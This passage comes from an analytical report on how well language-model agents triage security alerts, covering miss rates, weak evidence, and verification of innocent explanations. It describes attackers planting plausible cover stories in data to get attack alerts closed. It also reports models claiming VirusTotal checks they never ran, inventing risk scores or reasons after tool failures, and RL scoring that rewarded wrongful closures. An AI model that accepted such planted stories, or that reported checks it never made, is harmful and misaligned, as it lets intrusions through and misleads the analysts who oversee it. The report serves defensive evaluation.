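Two of the studies tested GPT-4o mini, and their results give a rough idea of how much error rates depend on the test. In Rieger's laboratory, where the model saw only the alert text, it missed 5% of attack alerts and flagged 73% of harmless ones. In SIABench, where it had traffic recordings, it missed 15% and flagged 43%. Both pairs of figures depend on the alerts and instructions as well as the model, so neither is the model's true error rate.

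Model generation explains some of the remaining differences. On SIABench, the 2025 models made far fewer errors than GPT-4o mini, and in Canale's company, Gemini 4 missed fewer attacks than Flash-Lite. Older results may therefore underestimate what models can do in late 2026. But Gemini 4, the newest model in the table, has the highest miss rate, so newer models still need to be tested on realistic alerts.

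All these tests contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a real queue, which inflates precision and makes small false-positive rates easy to overlook. GPT-5 flagged none of the 80 harmless alerts in SIABench, but its false-positive rate could be as high as nearly 4%, at 95% confidence. In a queue of 10,000 mostly harmless alerts, that would mean almost 400 needless escalations.

The mix of attacks also matters. Of the 225 attack alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, 220 came from scans of websites, so their miss rate mainly reflects how agents judge signs of scanning. The same agent could get a very different result on a test made up mostly of attacks using stolen accounts.

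Canale measured the effect of unfamiliar attacks more directly by leaving ten of the 26 attack types out of the labelled alerts used to train a small open model, Qwen3 4B. After one pass through the training data, the model wrongly closed 11% of alerts for familiar attack types and 36% for unfamiliar ones. A second pass reduced these figures to 2% and 13%. A company that trains a model on its own past cases could therefore get good test results and still miss a new kind of attack. To detect this weakness, it would need to test the model on attack types left out of the training data.

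Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, increased wrongful closures in all six runs, to 14–34% for familiar types and 43–86% for unfamiliar ones. Each run started from the model after one pass. The scoring may explain the increase. The model gained 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 point for closing an attack. It gained half a point for sending an attack for review and nothing for sending a harmless alert for review.

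If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it for review. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4, even for an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, which few SOCs would choose to close. Canale could not confirm that this reward scheme caused the increase, and a much larger penalty for closing attacks had mixed results.

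A model can miss some of an attack's alerts and still catch the attack. If an attack produces three alerts and a model wrongly closes each with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, it will close all three only 6.4% of the time. Errors on related alerts are unlikely to be independent, however, because whatever makes one look harmless may apply to the others. Counting alerts can also make a system look worse than it is if it wrongly closes more than a hundred alerts from one noisy scan, or better than it is if it escalates all of those but closes the only alert from a stolen account.

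### Why agreement with analysts is weak evidence

A security operations centre doesn't know the true cause of every live alert, so companies often report how often the model's verdict matches an analyst's. Stellar Cyber, a security software company, reports 99.7% agreement and a total of 138,475 alerts, but its closure counts imply only about 12,600 verdicts, or 9% of that total. If the agreement rate refers to those verdicts, analysts disagreed with about 38 of them. The percentage matters much less than whether those 38 were false alarms or attacks that the model would have closed.

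If attacks caused only 0.3% of alerts, a system that closed every alert would be 99.7% accurate, so even a genuine accuracy of 99.7% would not show that a model can recognise attacks.

Agreement between analysts and a model is even weaker evidence of the model's accuracy when the analysts see its verdict before deciding. They may accept a wrong verdict because they are busy or because the explanation sounds convincing. Their decision then goes into the records as the correct answer, so the model's error is counted as a success.

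The table uses the earlier hypothetical system, which handled 10,000 alerts and wrongly closed 20 of the 50 that came from attacks. It shows what a SOC would record under different methods of having analysts review every verdict.

| How analysts review the verdicts | Agreement | Recorded false-negative rate | Attacks missed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| They judge every alert independently and correctly | 99.8% | 40% | 0 |
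| They accept half of the wrong closures | 99.9% | 25% | 10 |
| They accept every verdict | 100% | 0% | 20 |

The model is the same in all three cases, but its agreement rate rises as the analysts catch fewer of its mistakes. This could partly explain Elastic's rise in agreement.

When a model disagrees with the reference answer, the reference answer may be wrong. Rieger and colleagues also asked their models to rate each alert's priority, and took the detection software's severity level as the right answer. By that measure, GPT-4.1 rated 16 of the 30 high or critical alerts too low. Some of those ratings may have been mistakes, but in other cases the software may have set the severity too high.

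A fairer comparison would have analysts judge a sample of alerts before seeing the model's verdicts, and would report disagreements about attacks separately from those about harmless alerts. Even then, the analyst and the model could make the same mistake, for example by both trusting the Leeds employee's Slack message about a week in Singapore.

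## How an unverified explanation produces a benign verdict

Suppose the employee's account signs in from Leeds at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:40, and the triage model closes the alert because of the Slack message about a week in Singapore. That verdict can be wrong even if everything the model found is accurate. The message should be less reassuring the more often a similar one would also turn up if a thief had the account.

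### From a travel message to a closed alert

The alert gives the model the times, network addresses and estimated locations of two successful sign-ins. The locations, Leeds and Singapore, are almost 11,000 kilometres apart, so one person would have had to travel at about 16,000 kilometres an hour to make both sign-ins.

To explain the sign-in, the model uses the Slack message, the employee's job managing sales in Asia and a calendar entry for the same week. It writes that the employee is in Singapore on business and that the sign-in is expected because it matches the trip. It then gives a benign verdict with high confidence.

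That justification depends on three inferences:

1. The account posted a message about being in Singapore, so the employee is in Singapore.
2. The employee is in Singapore, so the employee made the 9:40 sign-in.
3. The employee made the 9:40 sign-in, so the alert is harmless.

None of these follows from the evidence. Even a genuine trip would not explain the Leeds sign-in, which could have come from a home computer that was still fetching mail or from a thief.

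Reports on other kinds of alert can have the same gap. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which presents a method for assessing SOC reports with language models, includes a critique of a report that dismissed an alert as a false positive. The report asserted that the traffic served a business purpose but did not explain why legitimate business traffic would contain the specially crafted characters that the detection tool had flagged.

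People used travel to explain alerts before language models did triage. In a 2023 incident report, the security company Summit 7 attributed an alert to an employee using a VPN on a personal device while travelling. Its team concluded this after investigating further and interviewing the suspected user, and nothing suggests that they were wrong. An interviewer who knows the employee can also tell whether the right person is answering, whereas a model reading Slack has only an account name to identify the sender.

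### How the claim can fail

The statement may be false. The employee may have invented a business trip to cover for time off, or written the message as a joke. A dishonest employee may also want an innocent explanation on record before doing something that will raise an alert.

The explanation may be out of date. People cancel trips and leave the calendar entry in place, and a search for "Singapore" can return a message about last month's visit. A model that reads only a short extract may not have the message's date, which it needs to interpret a phrase such as "this week". A message on Monday about flying to Singapore on Wednesday also doesn't explain a sign-in from there on Tuesday.

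A thief may have written the statement, so using it to clear the sign-in assumes that nobody has stolen the account. The thief may not need to write anything, because they can learn from the employee's real messages where a sign-in would look normal.

For comparison, Tsegai and colleagues describe a harmless mail login that GPT-4.1 first called an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. A second agent objected that all the recorded logins came from one address inside the company's network, and a third reversed the verdict. Someone who had stolen the account could not have created that login history by posting a message.

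The failure is hardest to notice when the explanation is true but has nothing to do with the person using the session. The message, the calendar and even the airline might confirm that the employee is in Singapore, while a thief uses the account through a connection in the same city. Checking the trip more thoroughly would only make the wrong verdict look better supported.

The playbook for account takeovers in *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for security investigation agents, instead gathers evidence of how the account was used. It retrieves up to 200 sign-in events from the two days before and after the alert. It then looks up password resets, changes to multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), changes to group membership, and the programs that ran on the user's machine. If the Singapore session had changed the account's authentication settings at 9:45,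 a business trip would not explain the change.

Models sometimes confuse an account's owner with the person using it. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting insider threats in a synthetic company, includes a scenario in which an attacker named Jax deceives an employee named Chris over the phone. A session then appears on Chris's account from a new device on a home internet connection, while Chris's normal session continues. All eight models in the benchmark's "Tier B" connected the call to the new session and identified Jax as the attacker, but they also flagged Chris. DeepSeek marked Chris as suspicious even though it correctly described Chris as a victim of social engineering.

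The models cited Chris's normal session as evidence but did not use it to distinguish Chris from the intruder. They raised a false alarm about an innocent person, which is weak evidence of how often models miss attacks. But the same confusion could lead a model to dismiss a real attack in the Singapore case, by accepting the employee's good reason for being abroad as an explanation for whatever the thief did with the account.

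An explanation can identify the right source and still not show that the activity is safe. Alderson quotes an OpenAI incident report about a monitoring tool that detected a port sweep (an automated search for open network services) in the company's research environment on 27 June. Responders traced it to a known evaluation, ExploitGym. They also found that the evaluation was using a system called Artifactory as an improvised message board and a way to reach other parts of the network. This was two weeks before a breach at Hugging Face, and Alderson calls the timeline damning. The human responders correctly identified where the activity came from, but that did not settle whether a test should have been behaving that way.

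### What a statement is worth in odds

The value of a piece of evidence depends on two probabilities: how often it would turn up if the sign-in were harmless, and how often if it were an attack. Call their ratio L:

L = P(evidence | harmless) / P(evidence | attack)

odds of attack after the evidence = odds of attack before it / L

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose an account takeover and a harmless sign-in are equally likely (odds of 1 to 1) before the model looks for travel information. The model then finds that the employee booked a trip to Singapore three weeks earlier through the company's separate travel system.

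Perhaps 60% of harmless cases would come with such a booking, and the others would involve a VPN or travel that the employee arranged privately. If a thief had signed in from Singapore, a booking for the same city and week would usually be a coincidence, so it might exist in perhaps 2% of such cases. L is then 0.60 / 0.02 = 30, and the odds of an attack fall to 1 to 30, a probability of 1/31, or about 3%.

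Suppose the model finds only the Slack message. Such a message might again appear in 60% of harmless cases, but it could also appear in 50% of attacks, because a thief can write it or choose a location that fits what the employee has already posted. L is then only 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2, and the chance of an attack falls from 50% to about 45%.

The booking and the message fit the innocent explanation equally well. They differ only in how often they would appear during an attack, so a model that checks only how well evidence fits that explanation would give them the same weight. The table adds two variations.

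| Evidence | Present if harmless | Present if attack | L | Chance of attack, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier booking in a separate system | 60% | 2% | 30 | 3% |
| The same booking, if some thieves read it and match their location to it | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Message from the account | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 45% |
| Message from the account, if thieves post one more often than real travellers do | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 57% |

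A booking is much weaker evidence if the confirmation is in a mailbox that the thief can read, because the thief can take advantage of the booking even without being able to change it. If thieves mentioned trips more consistently than real travellers do, the model should treat a message about a trip as a sign of theft.

Once the model has seen one statement from an account, further statements from the same account should hardly change the odds, because anyone who controls the account could produce them all. Suppose the model has the message, the calendar entry and a reply confirming the trip, all from the employee's account. If it wrongly treats them as independent and assumes that each is five times as likely in a harmless case as in an attack, L is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and the chance of an attack falls below 1%.

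For most alerts, the chance of an attack is also much lower than even. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 impossible-travel alerts come from attacks, and the percentages for the original booking and message stay the same. The company could let the model close every alert with a travel message, or only those with a booking.

| Closing policy | Harmless alerts closed | Attack alerts closed | Closures that are correct | False-negative rate |
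|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close if there is a message | 5,940 | 50 | 99.2% | 50% |
| Close if there is an earlier booking | 5,940 | 2 | 99.97% | 2% |

Both policies save analysts almost the same amount of work, and a spot check of closed alerts would find few errors under either, but the message policy misses 25 times as many attacks. For a single alert, the message lowers the chance of an attack only from 1% to about 0.8%. The alert is probably benign almost entirely because attacks are rare, although the reason given in the model's justification would be the trip.

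### A job title and a bulk download

Staff records can cause the same problem without anyone planting a false explanation. Suppose an employee's account downloads 40,000 customer records one evening, which triggers an alert. The staff record lists the employee as a data analyst, and the model closes the alert on the grounds that analysts work with large amounts of data.

The record may be out of date, for example because the employee moved to another department a month ago but kept the old title and permissions. Or the record may be accurate and the employee may be the threat, for example because they are copying the customer list to take to a competitor. Someone else may also have stolen the analyst's account. In all three cases, the download looks normal for an analyst.

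The job title is weak evidence partly because it comes with access to the data. Suppose analysts make 90% of the company's harmless bulk downloads. Few other employees can reach the records, so analysts' accounts might also make 75% of the malicious ones. L is then 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, the same as for the Slack message, which lowers the chance of an attack from 50% to about 45%.

Up-to-date records do not solve this problem. Elastic's lookup flags people who are about to leave, which could help if the analyst has resigned, but not if the analyst has told nobody about the new job. To judge this download, the model would need information about why the analyst needed these records that evening, and a job title only describes what someone usually does.

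TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam* describes a 2025 case in which a North Korean operative used a stolen identity and forged documents to get a remote job at the security company Exabeam under the name "Trevor Roth". He passed a technical interview, a video interview, a background check and a check of his eligibility to work in the United States, so a staff lookup would have shown a properly hired employee.

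When a new hire at Exabeam first signed in, a threat intelligence feed (a service that lists known signs of attackers) linked his username to North Korean activity. The response team quietly isolated his laptop but considered that the feed might be wrong. "At first, we ascribed positive intent," said Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's chief information security officer. He explained that the team thought it might have the wrong person because the employee was so new.

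Meanwhile, the SIEM raised alerts about files from a malicious Zoom site, an attempted connection to an outside VPN, newly installed remote-desktop software and a streaming service. Kirkwood said that without the feed's warning, each of these alone might have seemed like noise. Exabeam's AI agent, Nova, analysed them together with the man's role and new-hire status and classified them as warranting a full investigation, and his employment ended on his first day.

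The employee being new made the human team more willing to consider an innocent mistake, and it also contributed to the agent's case for investigating. This is a single success reported by the company's own executives, so it cannot show how often an agent would get such a case right. The responders had also isolated the laptop because of the feed, which the new employee could not edit.

### What recent evaluations measure

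There is little direct evidence of how often stated travel or staff records cause false dismissals. The most relevant 2026 evaluations do not isolate either one as a cause of missed attacks.

The existing results for staff records are favourable. In Balde's experiment, the context file led the model to catch the only attack it had missed without it, and in Canale's simulated company, Flash-Lite passed more attacks to analysts with identity tables than without them. But the records in both experiments were accurate, so the results support giving a model good staff data but don't show what happens when a record is stale, or when an accurate record makes a dishonest employee look harmless.

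OpenSec, a benchmark for incident response agents, includes misleading evidence. The agent must judge how far to trust each source and distinguish evidence planted by an attacker from legitimate alerts. Across 240 episodes with six models, every model identified the real threat when it acted. The benchmark ranks models by whether they gather evidence before acting and reports the consequences of their false positives. It therefore tests for hasty action against harmless activity, the opposite of closing an alert too readily.

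Account takeovers can be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes even when nobody offers an explanation. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tests this on business accounts. Legitimate changes in a business's content, language or target country caused 109 of an agent's 138 false positives. Adding a stage that applied learned knowledge reduced the false positives to 41, including 32 caused by legitimate changes. The full system still missed 17 of 50 compromised accounts.

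That is a miss rate of 34%. The system judged changes in the accounts rather than statements about why they had changed, so these misses are not evidence that explanations mislead models. But the false positives show why a SOC would want explanations. The account of a business entering a new market can look a lot like a stolen one, and a reliable statement of the business's plans could prevent many false alarms.

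Model developers' own safety tests offer some indirect evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 in an automated audit of general behaviour. Such claims resemble an account holder's claim to be travelling, since the model has to decide whether a plausible statement is enough. Still, a model might accept its own user's claim of permission and be stricter when it investigates somebody else.

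Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in a surprising number of cases, the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. A triage model with the same tendency could present a guess about an employee's trip as an established fact. The card lists tests of overconfidence and "lazy investigation" but no evaluation of alert triage, so the size of any effect on false dismissals is unknown.

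A direct experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could take alerts from known account takeovers and show each one to a model under several conditions:

- with no travel information;
- with a travel statement from the stolen account;
- with an outdated calendar entry;
- with a genuine booking for an employee who really was away when the thief signed in.

The difference in false-negative rates between the first condition and each of the others would measure how much harm the added information does. If each condition used different alerts, researchers would need about 200 attack alerts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-negative rate from 10% to 20%. They would also need harmless alerts with the same kinds of information, because a model that ignored travel could avoid being misled but would escalate every alert caused by a real business trip.

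### Canale's cover-story test

Canale's experiment comes closest to measuring what happens when an attacker supplies the explanation. The cover stories concerned work on the company's systems rather than travel, and they appeared in data the attacker could write. The model had instructions to treat everything in the alert as untrusted.

Plain instructions on how to classify the alert, planted in the data, rarely worked. Canale compared the same cases with and without these instructions. Adding them caused Flash-Lite to close one more case and did not cause Gemini 4 to close any more.

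Plausible innocent explanations worked much more often. Canale first counted the attacks that each model closed with no planted text, then tried these explanations on the rest. The simulated attacker had up to eight attempts against Flash-Lite and up to four against Gemini 4. Canale repeated the test with a confidence limit, under which the model could close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9.

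| Result | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed with no planted text | 19 of 46 (41%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Remaining attacks closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Remaining attacks closed after all attempts, no confidence limit | 56% | 17% |
| Remaining attacks closed after all attempts, with the confidence limit | 30% | 8% |

Gemini 4 resisted repeated attempts better, since its rate did not rise after the first. On the first attempt alone, the two models' rates were too close to tell apart with so few cases. Gemini 4's 17% is four of 24 attacks, so the actual rate could plausibly be about 5% to 37%.

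The confidence limit roughly halved the success of cover stories for both models. The rest still succeeded because a convincing story can also raise a model's stated confidence. For every attack closed under the limit, the model's stated confidence in the wrong verdict was at least 0.9.

The simulated attacker learned the verdict after each attempt, which a real intruder usually would not. The first-attempt rates are a better guide to how an attacker without feedback would do, although someone who knew the company well might write a more convincing story the first time. The test also used fused alerts with no separate search of Slack, so it does not show how a model would weigh a planted message against other results from such a search.

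The difference between instructions and explanations matters when companies choose and test models. Developers often test resistance to prompt injection, in which someone places orders to the model in a document or web page. Anthropic, for example, reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. A cover story contains no orders, so a model can follow its instructions perfectly, treat the story as data, and still accept it as true.

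Keeping cover stories out of the data would solve only part of the problem. Without the confidence limit, Flash-Lite closed about 34 of the 46 attacks over the whole test, including 19 it had closed before the attacker planted anything.

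## How empty searches, past closures and self-review lead to missed attacks

Language models also dismiss attacks when nobody has planted an innocent explanation. Tsegai and colleagues recorded every step of 6,235 investigations and found that agents often dismissed real attacks after their searches returned nothing. Having the model review its own verdict made the results worse. Past closures may mislead a model in a similar way, although the evidence comes from outside alert triage.

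### How ALERT-BENCH tests an investigation

ALERT-BENCH, a test by Tsegai and colleagues (October 2026), replays four days of logs through a SIEM. During those four days, an attacker looked for hidden directories on a web server, scanned a WordPress site for weaknesses, probed other network services and gained administrator rights on one machine. Of the test's 1,247 alerts, 225 come from the attack.

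For each alert, an agent could fetch related alerts, search for a user name or network address, count alerts over a period and look for unusual spikes. It had no access to staff records, tickets or messages, so cover stories and job titles did not contribute to its mistakes.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Some of the counts below were calculated from the rates and scores they report.

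| Approach | How the model works | Tool calls allowed | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Searches briefly and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
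| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more.

A simple script that escalated every alert from two detection rules for web-server errors and closed the rest would have beaten all five agents. Those two rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on harmless activity in this sample, so the script would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The agents had no way of knowing this, and a real SOC could not rely on its rules to separate attacks from harmless activity so cleanly.

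GPT-4.1's limits alone don't explain the misses, because the same model missed only 3.1% of these attack alerts in AIDA, a system the researchers designed around their findings.

### What an empty search shows

ReAct closed 69 of 70 attack alerts (98.6%) when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 47 of 155 (30.3%) when at least one did. Direct-Prompt closed 80% of attack alerts after finding nothing, and the other four approaches each closed at least 88%. Each empty result seemed to count as further evidence that the alert was harmless. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

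An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. Suppose an agent investigating the Singapore sign-in searches for files that the account downloaded in the following hour and gets no results. The account may have downloaded nothing, or the agent may have searched for an email address when the file logs use staff numbers, converted the time zone wrongly, or searched before the logs arrived. Even if the search was sound, a thief might have spent that hour reading mail.

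AIDA itself missed an attack this way in another ALERT-BENCH scenario. An attacker tried one web path after another, but the agent searched for the exact path named in the alert. That path appeared only once in the sweep, so the search found only the original alert, and the system closed it. A search for the sender's address might have revealed the rest of the sweep.

A search can also return records but omit the important one. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes a query that returned only the ten most frequent values in each field. In one malware case, that limit silently dropped the eleventh address of the servers that controlled the infected machines. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

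Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give an exact condition for when missing evidence justifies a "no". Let S(q) be everything the question covers and S(E) everything the evidence covers. If the evidence contains no sign of the thing in question, the answer is "no" only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E)

An empty search shows that something did not happen only if the search covered all the records relevant to the question. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". A complete list of Monday's sign-ins can show that an account did not sign in that day, but not that the account was inactive, because the list leaves out other kinds of activity. A list of only the first 20 sign-ins can't show either.

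The researchers tested three fairly small models on pairs of questions with the same facts, changing only how much the evidence covered. Without special instructions, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". They did especially badly when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was incomplete. Larger models may do better, but SIEM searches often pose this problem, because a page of results may not show what was left out.

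In ALERT-BENCH, closing an alert after finding nothing worked no better than closing alerts at random. Across all five approaches, 1,148 investigations ended this way, and 18.4% of them involved attacks, compared with 18.0% of the whole test set. In the odds calculation used for the travel message, L would be about 1, so finding nothing barely changed the chance of an attack.

Empty searches account for only 211 of the 602 missed attacks across the five approaches. In the other 391, at least one search returned records and the agent closed the alert anyway. Better searching would help, but the agents also misjudged a lot of evidence they had found.

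### Whether empty searches cause the misses

The pattern in ALERT-BENCH does not prove that empty results cause false dismissals. A model already leaning towards a benign verdict may search less carefully and so find nothing. Some attacks may also leave few related records and look mild, making both an empty search and a benign verdict more likely.

Tsegai and colleagues report that the rate of benign verdicts on harmless alerts differed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether the searches found anything. This comparison has limited value because the agents closed nearly all harmless alerts anyway, so the rate had little room to rise. A better test would run the same attack alert twice, once with the real search results and once with them removed.

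*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models outside security, on ordinary questions that they answered using commercial data services. One service returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", without reporting an error. Ninety-four runs ended with no results because the service did not recognise a search term. The models tried another term in 11 of these runs and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, they told the user that nothing existed. They did not make this claim in control runs with a recognised term, so the empty results probably caused it.

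Most of the answers included some caution, and the question was about job levels rather than a security investigation. But the same mistake could happen in a SIEM, where one system might record "failed login" and another "authentication failure". In the study, giving the models a machine-readable list of accepted terms for the search field that caused the most trouble reduced failures from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89.

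The agents in ALERT-BENCH also gathered less evidence before closing alerts than before escalating them. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Only Direct-Prompt showed no difference. The gap may reflect the alerts themselves, because most closed alerts were harmless and most escalated ones came from web scans, which leave many records. Still, none of the five approaches required stronger evidence for a dismissal.

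### Why self-review made the verdicts worse

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both have a model check its own verdict. In ALERT-BENCH, each method introduced several times as many errors as it removed.

| Approach | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts broken | Attack alerts caught, before and after review | Harmless alerts escalated, before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 116, then 110 | 8, then 65 |
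| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | 121, then 67 | 16, then 69 |

Self-Refine mostly added false alarms. Chain-of-Verification was more harmful because its review raised the miss rate from 46% to 70%. It also escalated more harmless alerts, so it did not save analysts work.

In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed the model's verdict, the model had not retrieved any new records. It reread the same evidence, with its earlier reasoning still in view, and interpreted it differently. Chain-of-Verification's losses may occur because a checking question such as "Do other records confirm the attack?" leads to another empty search, which the model then treats as a reason to close the alert. The researchers did not test this explanation.

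Min and colleagues found similarly uneven effects when they added a self-check to a prompt that already explained when a "no" is justified. With Qwen3.5 9B, wrong "no" answers fell from 27% to 9%, but the model also answered "unknown" to 42% of the questions where "no" was right, up from 13%. With Gemma 4 12B, wrong "no" answers rose from 45% to 52%. A SOC therefore cannot assume that adding a review step will make the system more cautious.

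Voting among repeated runs did not help either. Self-Consistency, which takes a vote among three ReAct runs, missed 31 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt, probably in part because all three runs shared ReAct's weaknesses.

Different approaches made more varied mistakes. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, but each of the other 199 was escalated by at least one. A SOC that closed alerts only when all five agreed to close them would have missed 11.6% of the attack alerts, far fewer than with any one approach. But it would have sent 27% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for a single approach.

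### Checks that never happened

A model can also report the result of a check it never made. Elastic found this in its 2026 benchmark, which gives more than two dozen models the same 21 security requests, agent and tools. The benchmark includes a simulated break-in with a file whose identifier belongs to a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design, so VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, always reports it as malicious.

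In Elastic's benchmark, some models gave a VirusTotal verdict without looking up the file. Others invented a risk score for a user or machine when a tool could have provided the real one. An analyst reading only the final report could easily miss this, since "VirusTotal found nothing" reads the same whether or not the model ran the lookup. Elastic therefore records every tool call and its result, and caps an answer's score at 6 out of 10 if the model skipped a required call. Its post does not give the rate of invented checks.

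A related failure occurs when the model does call a tool but gets nothing usable back. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. They asked it for values held in fictional company systems and made every lookup fail. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either gave an answer that the tool's output did not support or invented a reason for not answering, such as a company policy.

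The rate of false reports depended heavily on how the tool signalled the failure. The model gave no false reports when the tool returned an error, but 45.3% of its responses were false when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". The rate for an ordinary empty result was 8.1%. When the researchers required the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded before answering, the overall rate fell to 0.87%. This suggests that a SOC's search tool should return a clear error when it lacks permission or cannot read a log, because an empty but normal-looking reply is more likely to mislead the model.

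Checking that the evidence is real will not catch every wrong verdict. The models in Canale's experiment did not cite any invented events, yet Gemini 4, even with search tools, closed 18 of the 46 alerts that showed it an attack.

### When one closure supports the next

A triage system may also repeat past mistakes because it treats them as correct. Elastic's pipeline, for example, gives the model recent cases from the same rule and tells it to treat the analyst's closing reason as the truth. Suppose an analyst wrongly accepts the trip to Singapore as an explanation and closes the alert as harmless. When the thief signs in from Singapore again the next day, the model finds a recent case with the same account and city and a benign verdict. If it closes the new alert too, there will be two benign cases to support closing the next one.

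This could greatly increase the chance of missing a whole attack. In the earlier example, the model had a 40% chance of wrongly closing each alert, independently of the others, so it closed all three of an attack's alerts 6.4% of the time. Suppose instead that each wrong closure raises the probability of wrongly closing the next alert to 70%. The model would then close all three 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 19.6% of the time, about three times as often.

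The 70% figure is invented, and the effect on SOC alerts remains an inference, but experiments with other kinds of agent show that models copy stored mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, agents tended to produce a similar answer, even when the stored answer was wrong. The paper compared four ways of managing the stored cases, using GPT-4o mini.

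| Task | Success rate with no new cases stored | With every case stored | With only cases that a language model approved | With only correct cases stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Planning a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Identifying types of network attack | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Storing every case, including the mistakes, clearly made the first two agents perform worse. The network agent is the closest to alert triage, but it gave only three fewer correct answers out of 1,200 when it stored everything. It also only had to name the type of attack from features of the traffic, not decide whether to close an alert.

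Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Memoir*, study a decision closer to the one a SOC makes. Their system uses past false positives to judge alerts from tools that scan source code for vulnerabilities. With a fixed set of past cases, it wrongly dismissed three of the six real vulnerabilities in the test. When it added new cases without checking them, it dismissed all six.

The reported rates fit a test set of 133 alerts and imply that the system with unchecked updates labelled all of them false positives. Its F1 score for recognising false positives still rose from 0.87 to 0.98, because 127 of the alerts were false. This is weak evidence, because the test set had only six vulnerabilities and it is unclear whether the figures are measurements. The paper calls the comparison an "illustrative scenario" and discusses what would follow "if the actual results show the same pattern".

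Errors in stored records can also persist. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports a test of conversational agents in which 80% of the distortions made to stored facts were still in memory at the end of the conversation. The distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the distorted record.

Even a correctly resolved past case can mislead if it only looks similar to the new one. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in computer clusters. The agent solved fewer incidents when it could search past ones by their symptoms than when it had no memory, because the search sometimes returned incidents with a different cause. Impossible-travel alerts carry the same risk. An employee's VPN and a thief's login can produce almost identical alerts, so the fact that an earlier alert was correctly closed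 as harmless is weak evidence that a new one is harmless too.

Xiong and colleagues got their best results by storing only cases with correct answers, which they could do because they already knew the answers. A SOC cannot do the same, because the wrong closures it most needs to keep out of the model's memory are the ones nobody has reopened.

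## How to verify stated travel, staff records and approvals

An analyst or model checking an innocent explanation has to confirm it in a source that the suspected account could not have written or altered, and connect it to the session or command that raised the alert.

### Five common claims

| Claim | Who can write the record | How it goes stale | What it proves if true | Independent check that ties it to the activity |
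|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Anyone in the employee's account, for a message or calendar entry; the travel office, for a booking in a separate system | The trip moves or falls through, and the entry stays | The employee had a reason to be in that city | The session came from the employee's company laptop, with a fresh and strong proof of identity |
| Job role | Personnel staff | The employee changes teams but keeps the old title | The kind of work the employee usually does | The data's owner confirms a task that needed these records at this time |
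| Approved maintenance | The team doing the work, and whoever approves it | The work finishes early or moves to another night | Someone planned work on that system | The approved plan names the account, machine and action in the log |
| Ticket number | Anyone who can open a ticket; anyone at all can quote a number | The ticket closes, and people go on citing it | A ticket exists | The ticket, opened in the ticketing system, has an approval that predates the activity and covers it |
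| Manager's approval | The manager, or anyone in the manager's account | People treat permission for one task as standing permission | The manager agreed to something | The manager confirms the account, action and time on a number stored before the alert |

Suppose an account switches off a security check on a payroll server at 2 a.m., and a message cites a change ticket to justify it. The ticket exists, a manager approved it two days earlier, and it covers 1 a.m. to 3 a.m. But the approved change was to restart a different server. An analyst who checked only the ticket number and the hours would miss this and close the alert.

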